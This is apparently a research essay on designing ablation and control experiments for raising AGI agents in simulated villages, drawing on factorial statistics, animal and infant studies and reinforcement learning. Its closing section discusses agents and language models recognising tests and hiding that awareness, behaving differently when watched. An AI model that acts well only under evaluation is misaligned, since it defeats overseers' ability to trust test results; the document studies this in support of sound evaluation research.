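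An animal needs its building stones, but an AGI may not, since it has no visual cortex that darkness could damage. Kohn describes a related distinction between supportive experiences, which keep an animal alive and working, and constructive ones, which shape its behaviour. An AGI could presumably do without much of what merely supports a human child, but nobody can tell the two kinds apart just by looking. For example, Kuo's work suggests that the curvature of an eggshell, which looks like mere packaging, constrains the embryo's movements in ways that eventually lead to walking and pecking.

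### Making a list that researchers can use

Researchers should be able to remove each component on the list while leaving the others more or less in place, so the list should include "the same individual every day" rather than "a loving home." If two components always occur together, like touch and smell in the first hour of a goat's life, researchers should treat them as one until they can separate them. They should also label each nested component with the one that contains it. They should record how much of each component the learner gets and how much it varies, because for the ducklings the wrong rate was as bad as silence and a perfectly steady rate was misleading.

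Researchers also need to look for components that nobody has thought of. David Miller, who studied how ducklings respond to alarm calls, argues that watching animals in natural conditions is essential to finding the less obvious causes of their behaviour. Gottlieb's experiments drew on observations of waterfowl and their young. *Lasting benefits of embryonic eavesdropping on parent-parent communication* combines observation and experiment in gulls, measuring how much parents call to each other at the nest and, over the same period, playing recordings of such calls to embryos. The human equivalent might be conversation that a child overhears, which a list of things adults do for children would miss.

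In a simulated village, researchers can record everything each agent perceives and list what nearly all of them experience, including the effects of their own actions. They can then build a second village from that list alone. If agents become kind in the original village but not in the second, the list is missing something, and the recordings are the best place to look for it. This check works only if the original village produces kind agents. If it doesn't, removing components can't yet show which ones kindness depends on, and the fault may lie in the agents' drives rather than their upbringing.

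## Choosing which combinations of components to remove

Once researchers have a list of components, they have to decide which ones to take out together. Suppose that agents in the simulated village learn to help strangers only if they can watch others helping and also have either a stable caregiver or peers. With A for the caregiver, B for peers and C for observation of others, the rule is:

C and (A or B)

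The researchers want to discover this rule. Each component can be present or absent, so there are 2³ = 8 possible villages. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that either all the agents in a village learn to help (1) or none do (0).

| Caregiver (A) | Peers (B) | Observation (C) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0 |
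| No | No | Yes | 0 |
| No | Yes | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | No | 0 |
| No | No | No | 0 |

### One component at a time

In a leave-one-out design, researchers remove one component at a time and keep all the others. The top four rows of the table show what they would find. Agents still help when only the caregiver or only the peers are removed, but they stop helping when observation is removed. A developer who concluded that both the caregiver and the peers could be removed would get agents that never help, as the fifth row shows. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that even a clean ablation does not show that components are independent.

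In an add-one-in design, researchers start from a bare village and add components. In the example, no single component produces any helping. If researchers keep each component they add, the order affects which one looks decisive. Adding observation, then the caregiver, then peers makes the caregiver look decisive, while swapping the last two makes peers look decisive.

Adding components works better when the village already has observation but neither a caregiver nor peers, because adding either one then brings helping back. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains the same point for language models, where researchers either corrupt one part of a working model or restore one part of a corrupted one. If the model needs two parts together, corrupting either changes the output, so researchers can find both this way. If either part is enough, they can find both only by restoring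 them one at a time. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this and combines the two methods.

Researchers can do something similar in the village by adding one condition after leave-one-out, a village that contains only the components whose removal did harm. If agents do well there, the other components were dispensable, at least for that outcome. If agents fail, some of the missing components probably substitute for one another, and a good way to start looking for them is to add the missing components back one at a time.

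### Pairs and larger groups

Removing every pair of components would also reveal the substitutes, because agents without both a caregiver and peers fail, but agents without only one of them succeed. If older siblings could also substitute for either one, however, removing any two of the three would leave one in place, and all three would still look dispensable. With six components, removing every group of three would add 20 more villages.

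A full factorial design tests every combination, so researchers can fill in the whole table and calculate each component's average effect. This is the success rate in villages with the component minus the rate in villages without it. Agents succeed in two of the four villages with a caregiver and one of the four without, so the caregiver's average effect is 2/4 − 1/4 = 1/4. The average effect is also 1/4 for peers, and it is 3/4 − 0 = 3/4 for observation.

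These averages don't show that the caregiver and peers are substitutes. For that, researchers need the interaction, which measures how much the effect of one component depends on another. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), which describes an eight-cell ablation of a recommendation system, gives the usual formula. If M₁₁ is the result with both components, M₁₀ and M₀₁ are the results with just one, and M₀₀ is the result with neither, the interaction is:

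M₁₁ − M₁₀ − M₀₁ + M₀₀

In villages with observation, this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the caregiver and peers. It is negative because they are substitutes, so having both adds less than the sum of their separate benefits. In villages without peers, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the caregiver and observation, because neither works without the other.

A component's average effect can also be small even when the component is necessary. If agents needed all six components on a list, they would succeed in only one village out of 64, and each component's average effect would be 1/32. Leave-one-out would show that all six were necessary.

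### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the credit for an outcome among the components. *Compositional RL* (2026), a study of language models that work in teams, describes the calculation. Researchers imagine adding the members in every possible order, note how much each member adds to the result when it joins, and average that member's contributions across all the orders. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the full result, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member that never changes the result gets nothing, and if two games are added together, each member's share is the sum of its shares in the two games.

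The village's three components can be added in six orders. Helping begins when the caregiver is added only if observation is already present and peers are not. This happens in one order, so the caregiver's share is 1/6. By the same reasoning, peers get 1/6. In the other four orders, helping begins when observation is added, so observation's share is 4/6, or 2/3.

The average effects of 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4 differ from these shares because an average effect weights every combination of the other components equally, while the Shapley value gives more weight to villages where the other components are all absent or all present. The Shapley shares add up to 1, which makes them convenient for dividing credit.

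The shares are less useful for deciding what to remove. A component that raised the success rate by 1/6 in every village would have the same share as the caregiver. But removing that component would always lower the success rate by 1/6, while removing the caregiver has no effect if peers remain and lowers the rate to zero if they don't. Developers need the individual cells to see this difference.

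*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five additions to a language-model agent, including tools, memory and planning. On a question-answering test with a small model, the agent averaged 0.233 over ten seeds with tools alone and 0.177 with all five additions. Planning had a negative Shapley value. Removing part of a young agent's environment may also improve its results, so researchers shouldn't assume that removals can only do harm.

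Liu also found additions that hurt in a small combination and helped in a larger one. For example, instructions for structured reasoning lowered the score when added to tools alone, but raised it when planning and reflection were also present. This reversal came from a single seed and may have been chance, since the larger combination scored 0.254 on that seed but 0.170 over ten seeds.

### What the designs cost

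For six components and ten seeds per village, the main designs cost:

| Design | Villages | Runs | What researchers would learn in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 7 | 70 | Observation is necessary |
| Leave-one-out and all pairs | 22 | 220 | The caregiver and peers are substitutes |
| Quarter of the full factorial | 16 | 160 | The average effects, unless larger interactions distort them |
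| Full factorial | 64 | 640 | The whole rule |

Ten seeds is only a round number, since how many are needed to support a conclusion depends on how much agents vary. The table also leaves out matched and yoked controls, which help rule out side effects of the removal itself.

The full factorial needs nine times as many runs as leave-one-out, but researchers can use every run to estimate the effect of every component. Each component is present in 320 runs and absent in 320, whereas leave-one-out compares ten runs with ten. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes the same advantage in a depression trial called IMPROVE-2. With 632 participants, its researchers could look for a small effect of any one component without running seven separate experiments. The gain in precision applies to average effects, though, and a claim about one village still rests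 on the ten runs in that village.

### Why fractions handle substitutes badly

In a fractional factorial design, researchers test a carefully chosen part of the full set of combinations. Suppose the other three components are language (D), correction (E) and a gradually widening world (F). For a quarter fraction, researchers can test all 16 combinations of A, B, C and D. They include E when an odd number of A, B and C are present, and F when an odd number of B, C and D are present. Each component is then present in eight villages and absent in eight.

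In this fraction, some effects are impossible to tell apart, a problem statisticians call aliasing. The interaction AB can't be separated from CE, AC from BE, AD from EF, AF from DE, BD from CF, or BF from CD, and AE, BC and DF can't be separated from one another. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, shows the same problem with four factors in eight runs, where AB can't be separated from CD. No choice of 16 villages could avoid aliasing entirely, because fitting all 15 pair interactions among six factors, along with the average effects, takes at least 22 runs, according to JMP's *Design That Avoids Aliasing of Main Effects and Two-Factor Interactions* (2026).

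In the example, correction has no effect at all. But in the fraction, agents succeed in a quarter of the villages with correction and half of those without, so correction appears to have an average effect of −1/4. Worse, all 16 results fit this false rule perfectly:

C and (A or not E)

The researchers might therefore conclude that, to help, agents need to observe others and have either a caregiver or no correction. Running more seeds would not reveal the mistake, because this rule and the true one predict the same results in every village they tested. Testing one more village, with observation but no caregiver, peers or correction, would distinguish them. The false rule predicts that agents there would help, but they don't.

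Researchers who test only a fraction of the possible combinations usually assume that large interactions are rare. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum* describes a trial of 16 of 32 possible combinations, in which interactions between two components cannot be distinguished from interactions among three. The researchers accepted this because their theory predicted no sizeable three-way interactions. *The Role of Machine Learning and Design of Experiments* recommends fractions only where interactions are negligible compared with average effects. This condition fails when components can substitute for each other. For example, the caregiver's effect is 1/2 in villages without peers and 0 in villages with them, and this difference of 1/2 is twice the caregiver's average effect of 1/4.

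A half fraction, with 32 villages and 320 runs, is a reasonable compromise. *A randomised fractional factorial screening experiment to predict effective features* used a half fraction to test six changes to the feedback in an audit report. This design aliases pair interactions only with four-way interactions, so researchers can tell one pair of substitutes from another.

### Finding a minimal sufficient set

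A minimal sufficient set is a group of components that produces the outcome but would not if any one of them were removed. The example has two such sets, the caregiver with observation and peers with observation. Researchers who remove components one after another, leaving each one out if the outcome still occurs, will find only one of these sets. The order of removal determines which one. If they remove the caregiver first, for example, they have to keep peers, so they find the set of peers with observation.

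Biologists met this problem when they tried to build a bacterium with as few genes as possible. In 2016, Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues, in *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*, divided a genome into eight segments and designed a reduced version of each. Each reduced segment supported a living cell when the other seven segments were complete, but a cell with all eight reduced segments did not live. The biggest difficulty was that some pairs of genes did the same essential job, and the design had removed one gene from one segment and its substitute from another. The team identified 26 genes as candidates to put back and, after further rounds, produced a living cell with 473 genes instead of 901. The new cell took about three hours to double, compared with one hour for the original.

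*Designing minimal genomes using whole-cell models* (Rees-Garbutt, Chalkley and colleagues, 2020) used a simulated bacterium to find two different small genomes, with 256 and 237 genes. One kept the genes for importing phosphate and the other kept those for importing phosphonate. A cell can get the phosphorus it needs from either. The smaller genome also lacked 17 genes that had looked essential when removed singly. The team does not trust those removals, because the simulation covers only one generation and a cell can survive that long on molecules it started with. Even within that generation, only a third of the cells with the smaller genome divided, compared with 89% of those with the larger one.

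Starting with the full village and removing components can also stop too early. Suppose rough peers frighten an agent that has no caregiver to calm it, while a caregiver smothers an agent that has no peers. Removing either one alone harms the agent, so the researchers keep both, although an agent with neither might do well. They would discover this only by starting with very small villages and adding components.

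In a search from below, researchers have to test groups of components. If they added one at a time and kept only what helped, they would end up with nothing in the example, because no component there helps by itself. With six components, 22 villages cover every set of up to two, enough to find both minimal sets in the example. If the smallest sufficient set had four components, they might need up to 57 of the 64 possible villages, so it makes sense to use leave-one-out first and include whatever it shows to be necessary in every village.

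Finding several sets is useful because they may require very different amounts of resources. If the caregiver has to be a live human but peers can be other agents running at full speed, an upbringing with peers and observation could be much faster than one with a caregiver.

### Dose, age and rescue

Testing a component at several levels lets researchers look for a threshold beyond which more of it adds little, which they can't do by only including or removing it. Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, varied a caregiver's responsiveness in a simulated room that also held an infant agent and two balls. The infant could start a game by pointing, and the caregiver responded in 1%, 5%, 20%, 80%, 95% or 99% of episodes, depending on the training run. Infants with highly responsive caregivers became better at predicting difficult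 scenes involving the caregiver and the balls.

Researchers can study timing by removing the same amount of a component at different ages. In *Adolescent Social Isolation Induces Persistent Impairments in Emotional Discrimination and Helping Behavior*, Lee, Lu and Zuo (2026) isolated mice for two weeks, starting either at weaning (day 21) or at day 90. The mice isolated early could not tell stressed mice from unstressed ones and did not groom stressed mice normally. Those isolated as adults could still tell the difference but also groomed stressed mice less. A researcher who had measured only grooming might have concluded that age made no difference.

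The mice isolated early still had deficits after two months of company. But in *Pro-social 50-kHz ultrasonic communication in rats*, rats isolated for four weeks after weaning recovered their response to friendly calls after one week with peers. The results don't conflict, because the species and the tests differ. A rescue may fail because the company came too late, was too brief or was of the wrong kind. Recovery with peers doesn't show that peers are necessary, because in the village, agents that had grown up with neither a caregiver nor peers would recover if given either one.

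A component at one age can also substitute for the same component at another. If an agent needs a caregiver either in infancy or later, but not both, removing the caregiver from one period at a time would do no harm. But the number of combinations grows quickly. If researchers divided an upbringing into three periods and varied six components separately in each, they would need 2¹⁸ = 262,144 villages to test every combination. They should probably test combinations across periods only for the few components that seem to matter.

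### Varying the reward function as well

The analysis so far assumes a fixed reward function, but an agent's drives can change which components it needs. Suppose the village rule holds for agents with weak social drives, while agents with strong ones learn to help from observation alone. The caregiver's average effect is then 1/4 with weak drives and 0 with strong ones. Pooling the two groups would give 1/8, which is wrong for both. Researchers should therefore treat the reward function as another factor and report results for each version separately. Testing two versions doubles the number of runs, to 140 for leave-one-out and 1,280 for the full factorial.

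Varying the strength of the agents' drives may be worth the extra cost, because developers can choose the reward function. If stronger drives make a caregiver unnecessary, strengthening them could save months of live human company. But drives that are too weak could make every component look useless, since agents would fail with or without it.

Doyle and colleagues show how much the reward function can matter even when the environment stays the same. They gave infant agents five different kinds of curiosity, such as a reward for novelty or for improving their predictions. Depending on the reward, the infants started a game with the caregiver in 14% to 91% of episodes. An infant that rarely starts a game has little chance to benefit from a responsive caregiver. However, because of limited computing power, the team varied the caregiver's responsiveness under only one of the five rewards, so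 the experiment does not show how far the value of a responsive caregiver depends on the reward. Social drives might also behave differently from these curiosity rewards.

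## Choosing what takes the place of a removed component

Removing a playmate from the simulated village, like removing the caregiver, takes away several things at once. The agent has more unoccupied time, hears less speech, and no longer gets the reward that play brought. The playmate also led it to places it would not have visited alone. Because a playmate of the same age improves at about the same rate, their games got harder as the agent got better.

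Leaving a gap where the component was can also cause problems. A simulated agent usually perceives the world as a fixed-length list of numbers, some of which give the playmate's position. If programmers delete the playmate and leave those numbers at zero, the agent may in effect perceive a motionless playmate at position zero. Researchers therefore usually need to replace the playmate with something, and their choice determines which of the losses they measure.

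### Statues and recordings

The simplest replacement is an inert one, such as a statue of the playmate. It keeps the agent's inputs normal, so comparing a village with a statue to one with a gap shows whether the gap itself did harm. But a statue doesn't move or speak, so agents raised with one still lose everything else a playmate provides.

Researchers can record everything a playmate does in one run and replay it to a new agent in another. The new agent gets the same movement and speech, but the playmate never responds to what the agent does.

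The best-known comparison of live and recorded speakers comes from research on how babies learn speech sounds. Young babies can tell the sounds of all languages apart, but between 6 and 12 months they become much worse at distinguishing foreign ones. In *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003) gave American nine-month-olds twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks with Mandarin speakers, who read to them and played with them. A control group had similar sessions in English. The babies then heard a repeating Mandarin syllable and had to turn their heads when it changed to a similar one. The Mandarin group scored 65.7% and the English group 56.7%, where guessing would give 50%.

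In a second experiment, other babies either watched DVD recordings of the same speakers and materials or heard only the sound. Neither group did better than the babies who had heard only English. The recordings provided about 49,900 syllables on average, compared with 33,100 in the live sessions, so too little speech was not the reason.

The groups were small, with 10 babies finishing the live Mandarin sessions and 11 the English ones. Given the published standard errors, the live Mandarin group's true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 16 percentage points. The researchers assigned babies at random within each experiment, but not to live or recorded speech. Six of the 16 babies in the live Mandarin group didn't finish, compared with one of 16 in the video group, so the live group may have ended up with calmer babies.

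The recordings also removed more than the speaker's reactions. Babies paid less attention to them, averaging 3.5 on a five-point scale with a live Mandarin speaker, 2.8 with video and 1.5 with sound alone. The live speakers used the babies' names, and up to three babies sat in the room together. The presence of other babies may matter. UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018) describes a later experiment in which Kuhl and two colleagues let 31 nine-month-olds start language videos by touching a screen, either alone or beside another baby. The paired babies' brain responses showed more mature processing of the sounds, especially if they had met many different partners. The number of videos they watched did not explain the difference.

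Kuhl and a colleague also found that American babies could learn Spanish sounds from live tutors. But recordings sometimes work too. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* cites an experiment in which babies regained the ability to tell apart faces of another race after watching daily videos for three weeks. In another experiment it cites, one-year-olds regained the ability to tell apart foreign musical rhythms after listening to a CD at home. So live company may help with some outcomes and be unnecessary for others.

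In a simulation, a replayed playmate may also hold out food to an empty spot or wait at a door for someone who isn't coming, and the agent may learn to ignore it. Researchers can avoid this by deleting the agent from the playmate's inputs instead of replaying the playmate. The playmate then cannot perceive the agent but otherwise acts normally, so it still walks around walls and talks sensibly to everyone else.

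### Yoked controls

A yoked control is a subject that receives the same stimulation as another subject but cannot influence it. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein used this design with kittens raised in the dark. For three hours a day, they put the kittens in a lit carousel in pairs. One kitten in each pair walked, and its movements carried the other around, so both saw much the same things. The researchers then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, which has a shallow side and an apparent drop. Only the kittens that had walked distinguished the two sides.

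A passenger kitten might fail the cliff test because riding had made it timid. Hein and his colleagues tested this by covering one eye while a kitten walked and the other while it rode. The kitten passed the test with the eye it had used for walking and failed with the other. Timidity could not explain this difference between the eyes.

Other laboratories had trouble repeating the original result. Yoking had matched what reached the kittens' eyes but not what they attended to, and in 1988 Walk and colleagues asked whether the kittens that were carried had paid less attention. Kittens given toy racing cars to watch learned to tell shallow from deep without walking, while kittens that had similar light but less to interest them did not.

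Goldstein, King and West (2003), in *Social interaction shapes babbling*, applied the design to eight-month-old babies and their mothers. The idea came from songbirds. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* describes how female cowbirds move a wing after hearing a song they prefer, which influences what the males learn to sing. Each group had 15 mothers. After ten minutes of ordinary play, mothers in one group smiled at their babies, moved closer and touched them as soon as the babies babbled. Mothers in the yoked group responded in the same ways, but when an experimenter told them to, following the timing of a mother in the other group.

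Babies whose mothers responded when they babbled went on to babble more, and their babbling became more mature. The mothers responded with smiles and touch, so the babies could not have improved by copying speech. In *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* (2008), mothers of slightly older babies did speak, and the babies quickly changed their babbling when the speech followed it. These effects are short-term. An experiment with 15 babies per group will usually miss a difference much smaller than one standard deviation, so a null result would have meant little.

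### Quail chicks that could trigger a call

A clear example of the design is an experiment with bobwhite quail, whose chicks normally prefer the maternal call of their own species. Harshaw, Tourgeman and Lickliter (2008), in *Stimulus Contingency and the Malleability of Species-Typical Auditory Preferences in Northern Bobwhite*, placed day-old chicks one at a time in an arena with loudspeakers. For some chicks, a Japanese quail's maternal call played whenever the chick called. Each yoked chick heard the call on the schedule another chick had produced. A day later, the researchers played both species' calls from opposite sides and recorded where each chick spent its time.

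| Training with the Japanese quail call | Chicks | Preferred Japanese quail | Preferred bobwhite | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 4 | 28 | 8 |
| 5 minutes, responsive | 37 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| 5 minutes, yoked | 31 | 8 | 18 | 5 |
| 8 minutes, responsive | 31 | 10 | 13 | 8 |
| 8 minutes, yoked | 31 | 2 | 21 | 8 |
| 10 minutes, responsive | 34 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 10 minutes, yoked | 29 | 4 | 17 | 8 |
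| 5 minutes, responsive at irregular intervals | 32 | 18 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 minutes, yoked to the irregular schedule | 24 | 8 | 15 | 1 |

Five minutes of responsive calls removed the usual preference, but yoked calls had no significant effect. The effect was strongest in chicks that heard a call after one, two or three of their own, with the number varying at random. They came to prefer the wrong species, although they had heard its call only about 21 times, compared with 35 for chicks that got a response every time. After ten minutes of training, however, responsive and yoked chicks no longer differed significantly. The researchers suggest that the chicks lost interest. If they had tested only ten-minute sessions, they might have concluded that a chick's influence over the calls didn't matter.

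Yoking did not remove influence completely. Each yoked chick called about 30 times in a five-minute session. If the calls were unrelated to the playbacks, the one-second periods after those calls covered about a tenth of the session, so three or four of the 35 playbacks would have seemed like answers. In a simulation, researchers can count these coincidences and delay the responses that would cause them.

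Harshaw and colleagues also excluded chicks that stayed silent during responsive training (13 of 47 in the ten-minute sessions), but they mention no such exclusion for yoked chicks, so the responsive group may have contained livelier birds. A fairer comparison would screen every chick before assigning it to a group.

Even when the groups are identical, a responsive call comes just after the chick has called, when it is probably alert, while a yoked chick hears calls timed to another bird's. Alertness alone could then produce the difference between the groups, even if the chick's influence over the calls has no effect. With artificial agents, researchers can separate the effects of alertness and influence by having a playmate act whenever the agent is looking at it, regardless of what the agent has just done.

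### Replacing the partner with something that isn't social

A response does not always need to come from a person or an animal. *Timely responses—even from a car—drive babies' learning* (Dean, 2024) describes a Cornell study that used a remote-controlled car. More than 60 babies aged seven or eight months spent ten minutes with either the car or a stranger, according to The Sector's *Responding to babble helps to drive baby language learning*. For some babies, the car rolled forward and made a vowel sound when they babbled. For others, it did so on a yoked schedule. The stranger's responses varied in the same way.

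When the car or stranger stopped responding for two minutes, babies in all the groups babbled more. The increase was largest among babies with the responsive car, apparently because they had come to expect an answer from it. This shows that a replacement without a face can still be socially interesting to a baby, so researchers cannot assume that a machine is a non-social control. It doesn't show that a car could replace a parent, because the test measured an expectation formed in ten minutes.

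A similar result comes from marmosets, small monkeys that exchange calls with their parents. *A mechanism for punctuating equilibria during mammalian vocal development* describes an experiment in which one infant twin often heard a recorded parental call in response to its own and the other twin seldom did. The frequency of responses had the same effect on the infants' calls whether the responses came from a loudspeaker or a real parent. However, the infants spent about 23 hours a day with their families, so the loudspeaker replaced the parents only briefly. Researchers have also built artificial monkey mothers that respond to the infant.

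In the village, a matched non-social source would provide the same information as a playmate, but without a companion. If the playmate shows the agent where food is, a light could come on at the same places and times instead. If agents with the light turn out as well as agents with the playmate, the playmate's information probably mattered more than its company.

### What an AI could learn from video

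Yoked controls can also be used with artificial agents. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, modeled their study on the kitten experiment and trained pairs of agents on 57 Atari video games. The active agent played, and both agents learned from the resulting data in the same order. The passive agent generally failed to learn to play well, although the same data had been enough for its partner. Inattention cannot explain the difference, because both agents processed all the data.

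The likely reason is that an agent's guesses about untried actions are often wrong. An active agent that overestimates an action will try it and correct the guess when the result is poor. A passive agent cannot do this, so the error can remain until it has to play for itself. In another version of the experiment, the passive agent started as an exact copy of a trained player and kept learning from that player's games. Its own play soon got much worse in all but the easiest games.

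Passive agents did better relative to their active partners when those partners made more random moves, because the data then covered more of the actions that a good player avoids. A larger store of past games mostly just delayed the decline.

These results bear on Byrnes's suggestion that an AGI might learn largely from video. The finding that babies learned no Mandarin from DVDs is fairly weak evidence against it, because the babies paid less attention to the screen and an AI could process every frame. Learning speech sounds is also very different from learning concern for other people. The Atari result is more worrying, because the passive agents still played badly even though they received the active agents' moves and rewards, which an ordinary video does not contain.

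But they failed at choosing actions. An AGI might still learn from video what people are like and what makes them happy or sad, then learn how to treat them through practice. A useful experiment would compare agents that live with people, yoked agents that receive recordings of those same interactions, and agents that receive the recordings followed by a short period of live practice. If the agents given practice do as well as those that live with people, developers could replace most of the live human company with recordings. The experiment should test concern for people's feelings and concern for their approval separately, since Byrnes expects video to work only for concern for feelings.

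### Matching experience, computing and reward

A replacement can still leave an agent with less experience than it would have had with a playmate. Researchers can give every agent the same number of steps in the world and the same number of learning updates. But a playmate that is also learning may use as much computing power as the agent, so with the same total computing power, an agent without a playmate could train for twice as long. If the solitary agent catches up in that time, the playmate only sped up learning.

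Reward is harder to match. Suppose an agent earns 1,000 units of reward a year, 400 of them from play with a playmate, so removing the playmate leaves 600. Giving the agent the missing 400 at random times might teach it to repeat whatever it happened to be doing. Multiplying all its remaining rewards by 5/3 would also restore the total without changing which behaviour is best, though it may change how fast the agent learns. To match difficulty, researchers could give the solitary agent puzzles that adjust until it succeeds as often as it would against the playmate.

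Matching can also hide the effect that researchers are looking for. If play makes agents kind because it is rewarding, agents without a playmate may become just as kind once researchers restore the reward. The playmate would still matter in a village where nobody restored the reward. Researchers should therefore report both the unmatched comparison, which shows what happens if a developer leaves the playmate out, and the matched one, which helps explain why.

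### Retuning the learning settings

Every learning program has settings, such as how often the agent acts randomly and how much it changes after a mistake. Programmers usually adjust these in the intact environment, which gives that environment an unfair advantage. For example, when agents act randomly 5% of the time, those with a playmate might help in 80 of 100 trials and those without one in only 40. At 20%, the scores might be 78 and 75. With each group at its best setting, the difference falls from 40 trials to 5, because the original setting didn't suit solitary agents, which had nobody to lead them to new places.

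Researchers should therefore retune each condition separately, trying the same number of settings in each, and then compare the conditions on new seeds. If they reused the seeds they tuned on, some of the best scores would be due to luck. For the seven villages in the leave-one-out design described earlier, trying five settings with three seeds each would add 105 runs to the original 70. The reward function should stay the same, because changing it would create a different kind of learner.

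Researchers also need to check that each control did its job before they attribute a remaining difference to the component.

| Possible confound | Control | Result that would show the control had failed |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is itself an unusual environment | An inert figure in the playmate's place | The agent follows the figure or tries to talk to it |
| Less movement and speech | A playmate replayed from another run | The agent looks at the replayed playmate much less than at a live one |
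| Loss of influence mixed with loss of stimulation | A yoked playmate, or one that cannot perceive the agent | The playmate's actions follow the agent's more often than chance would produce |
| Less information | A non-social source, such as a light that marks food | The agent finds less food than it would with the playmate |
| Less experience or computing | Equal steps and updates, or an equal total budget | The totals differ between conditions when training ends |
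| Less reward | All rewards multiplied by the same number | Total reward still differs between conditions |
| Tasks no longer get harder as the agent improves | Puzzles that adjust to the agent | The agent succeeds much more or less often than it would against the playmate |
| Settings that suit only the intact village | Separate retuning with equal effort | The best setting in one condition is at the edge of the range tried |

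## Measuring the result and setting the number of runs

In the examples so far, an agent's score is how often it helps a stranger in 100 trials. A high score shows that an agent helps, but not why. If villagers usually gave it food for helping, it may have learned to help for the food, as a rat learns to press a lever. Developers want an agent that helps because it cares how the stranger feels.

In a brain-like AGI, the two cases would differ in where the reward comes from. A habit trained with food should fade once the food stops, whereas an agent with Sympathy Reward would keep getting reward from the stranger's relief. This difference appears only if the agent keeps learning during the test. Researchers often switch learning off when they test artificial agents, and then even a pure habit will not fade.

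### Telling a motive from a habit

To separate a motive from a habit, researchers can change the things a habit depends on. They can test the agent in a situation it has never met, such as a stranger trapped behind a gate, and with strangers who look and talk unlike anyone in the village. They can require the agent to give up food or time to help, and make sure it gets no food or praise for helping. They should also repeat the tests long after the upbringing ends to see whether its effects last.

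Psychologists have used several of these tests with children. In *Testing the bounds of compassion in young children*, a child works for a sticker beside a slow puppet. In one condition, the child loses the sticker by stopping to help the puppet. In another, the child already has the sticker and can help without losing it, and in a third, the child doesn't expect a sticker. *Why help others?* reviews experiments in which toddlers kept helping when they had to give up a game or lend their own blanket to an experimenter who felt cold.

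A reward can also change the motive that researchers are trying to measure. According to *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations*, more four- and five-year-olds helped when an experimenter promised them a reward, but 20-month-olds who had received rewards for helping later helped less. A test that gives a reward can therefore distort the results of the next test. With artificial agents, researchers can avoid this by saving each agent at the end of its upbringing and using a fresh copy for every test.

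Even toddlers' helping may be partly trained. In *Happily Unhelpful*, parents named praise as one of the main reasons their children helped, and one mother praised her 23-month-old for help she described as usually unhelpful. In the village, researchers can log every reward that follows an act of helping, then test the agent on kinds of help that were never rewarded.

### When an agent fails to help

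An agent that doesn't help may not care, or it may care but not know how to help. It may also care and know how, but fail to show it in this particular test. Researchers can distinguish these cases by offering a reward for helping and by trying other tests:

| Why the agent fails the test | If helping earns food | In a different test without food |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks the motive | It helps | It still doesn't help |
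| It lacks the skill | It still doesn't help | It helps only if the new test needs other skills |
| The test doesn't elicit the motive | It probably helps | It helps |

The mice that Lee and colleagues isolated as adults could still tell stressed companions from calm ones but groomed them less, which looks more like a loss of motive than of skill. The timing of the test also matters. Gottlieb's ducklings seemed unaffected by a recording until a day later. Before comparing villages, researchers should check that most but not all agents from the intact village pass the test, because a test that is too easy may hide a loss.

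Research on babies shows how hard it is to rule out a bad test. In 2007, J. K. Hamlin and two colleagues showed 6- and 10-month-olds a puppet trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down, and most babies later reached for the helper. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* proposed that babies simply like whichever character they have seen with a bouncing climber. In reply, Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, compared the effects of bouncing and a social cue, and concluded that babies' choices depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal.

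Later attempts to repeat the original result mostly failed. In Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, only 16 of 32 babies reached for the helper, even though Hamlin had advised on the procedure. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) combined data on 567 babies from 37 laboratories, and 49.34% of those who saw the social version chose the helper. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* used a scene with a ball, measured where babies looked, and found a preference for the helper. Looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching. The large study is strong evidence that babies of that age don't reliably reach for the helper in the hill scene, but they may still show a preference in some other way.

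### Agents that recognise a test

If strangers appear in the village only during tests, an intelligent agent will work out that a stranger means a test. An agent with Approval Reward might then help the stranger in order to impress the researchers, even if it didn't care about the stranger at all.

Today's language models often recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, and the newest model in each company's family did best. Li and colleagues point out that this can distort results in either direction, because a model may behave well when it 
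thinks it is being tested, or badly when it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences.

Models don't always mention that they have recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of tests in which the model mentioned this unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Researchers who counted only spontaneous remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

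Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that in each of the six models they studied, the activity of at least one layer separated test prompts from ordinary ones fairly well. However, this activity barely predicted which answers would mention a test, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of awareness.

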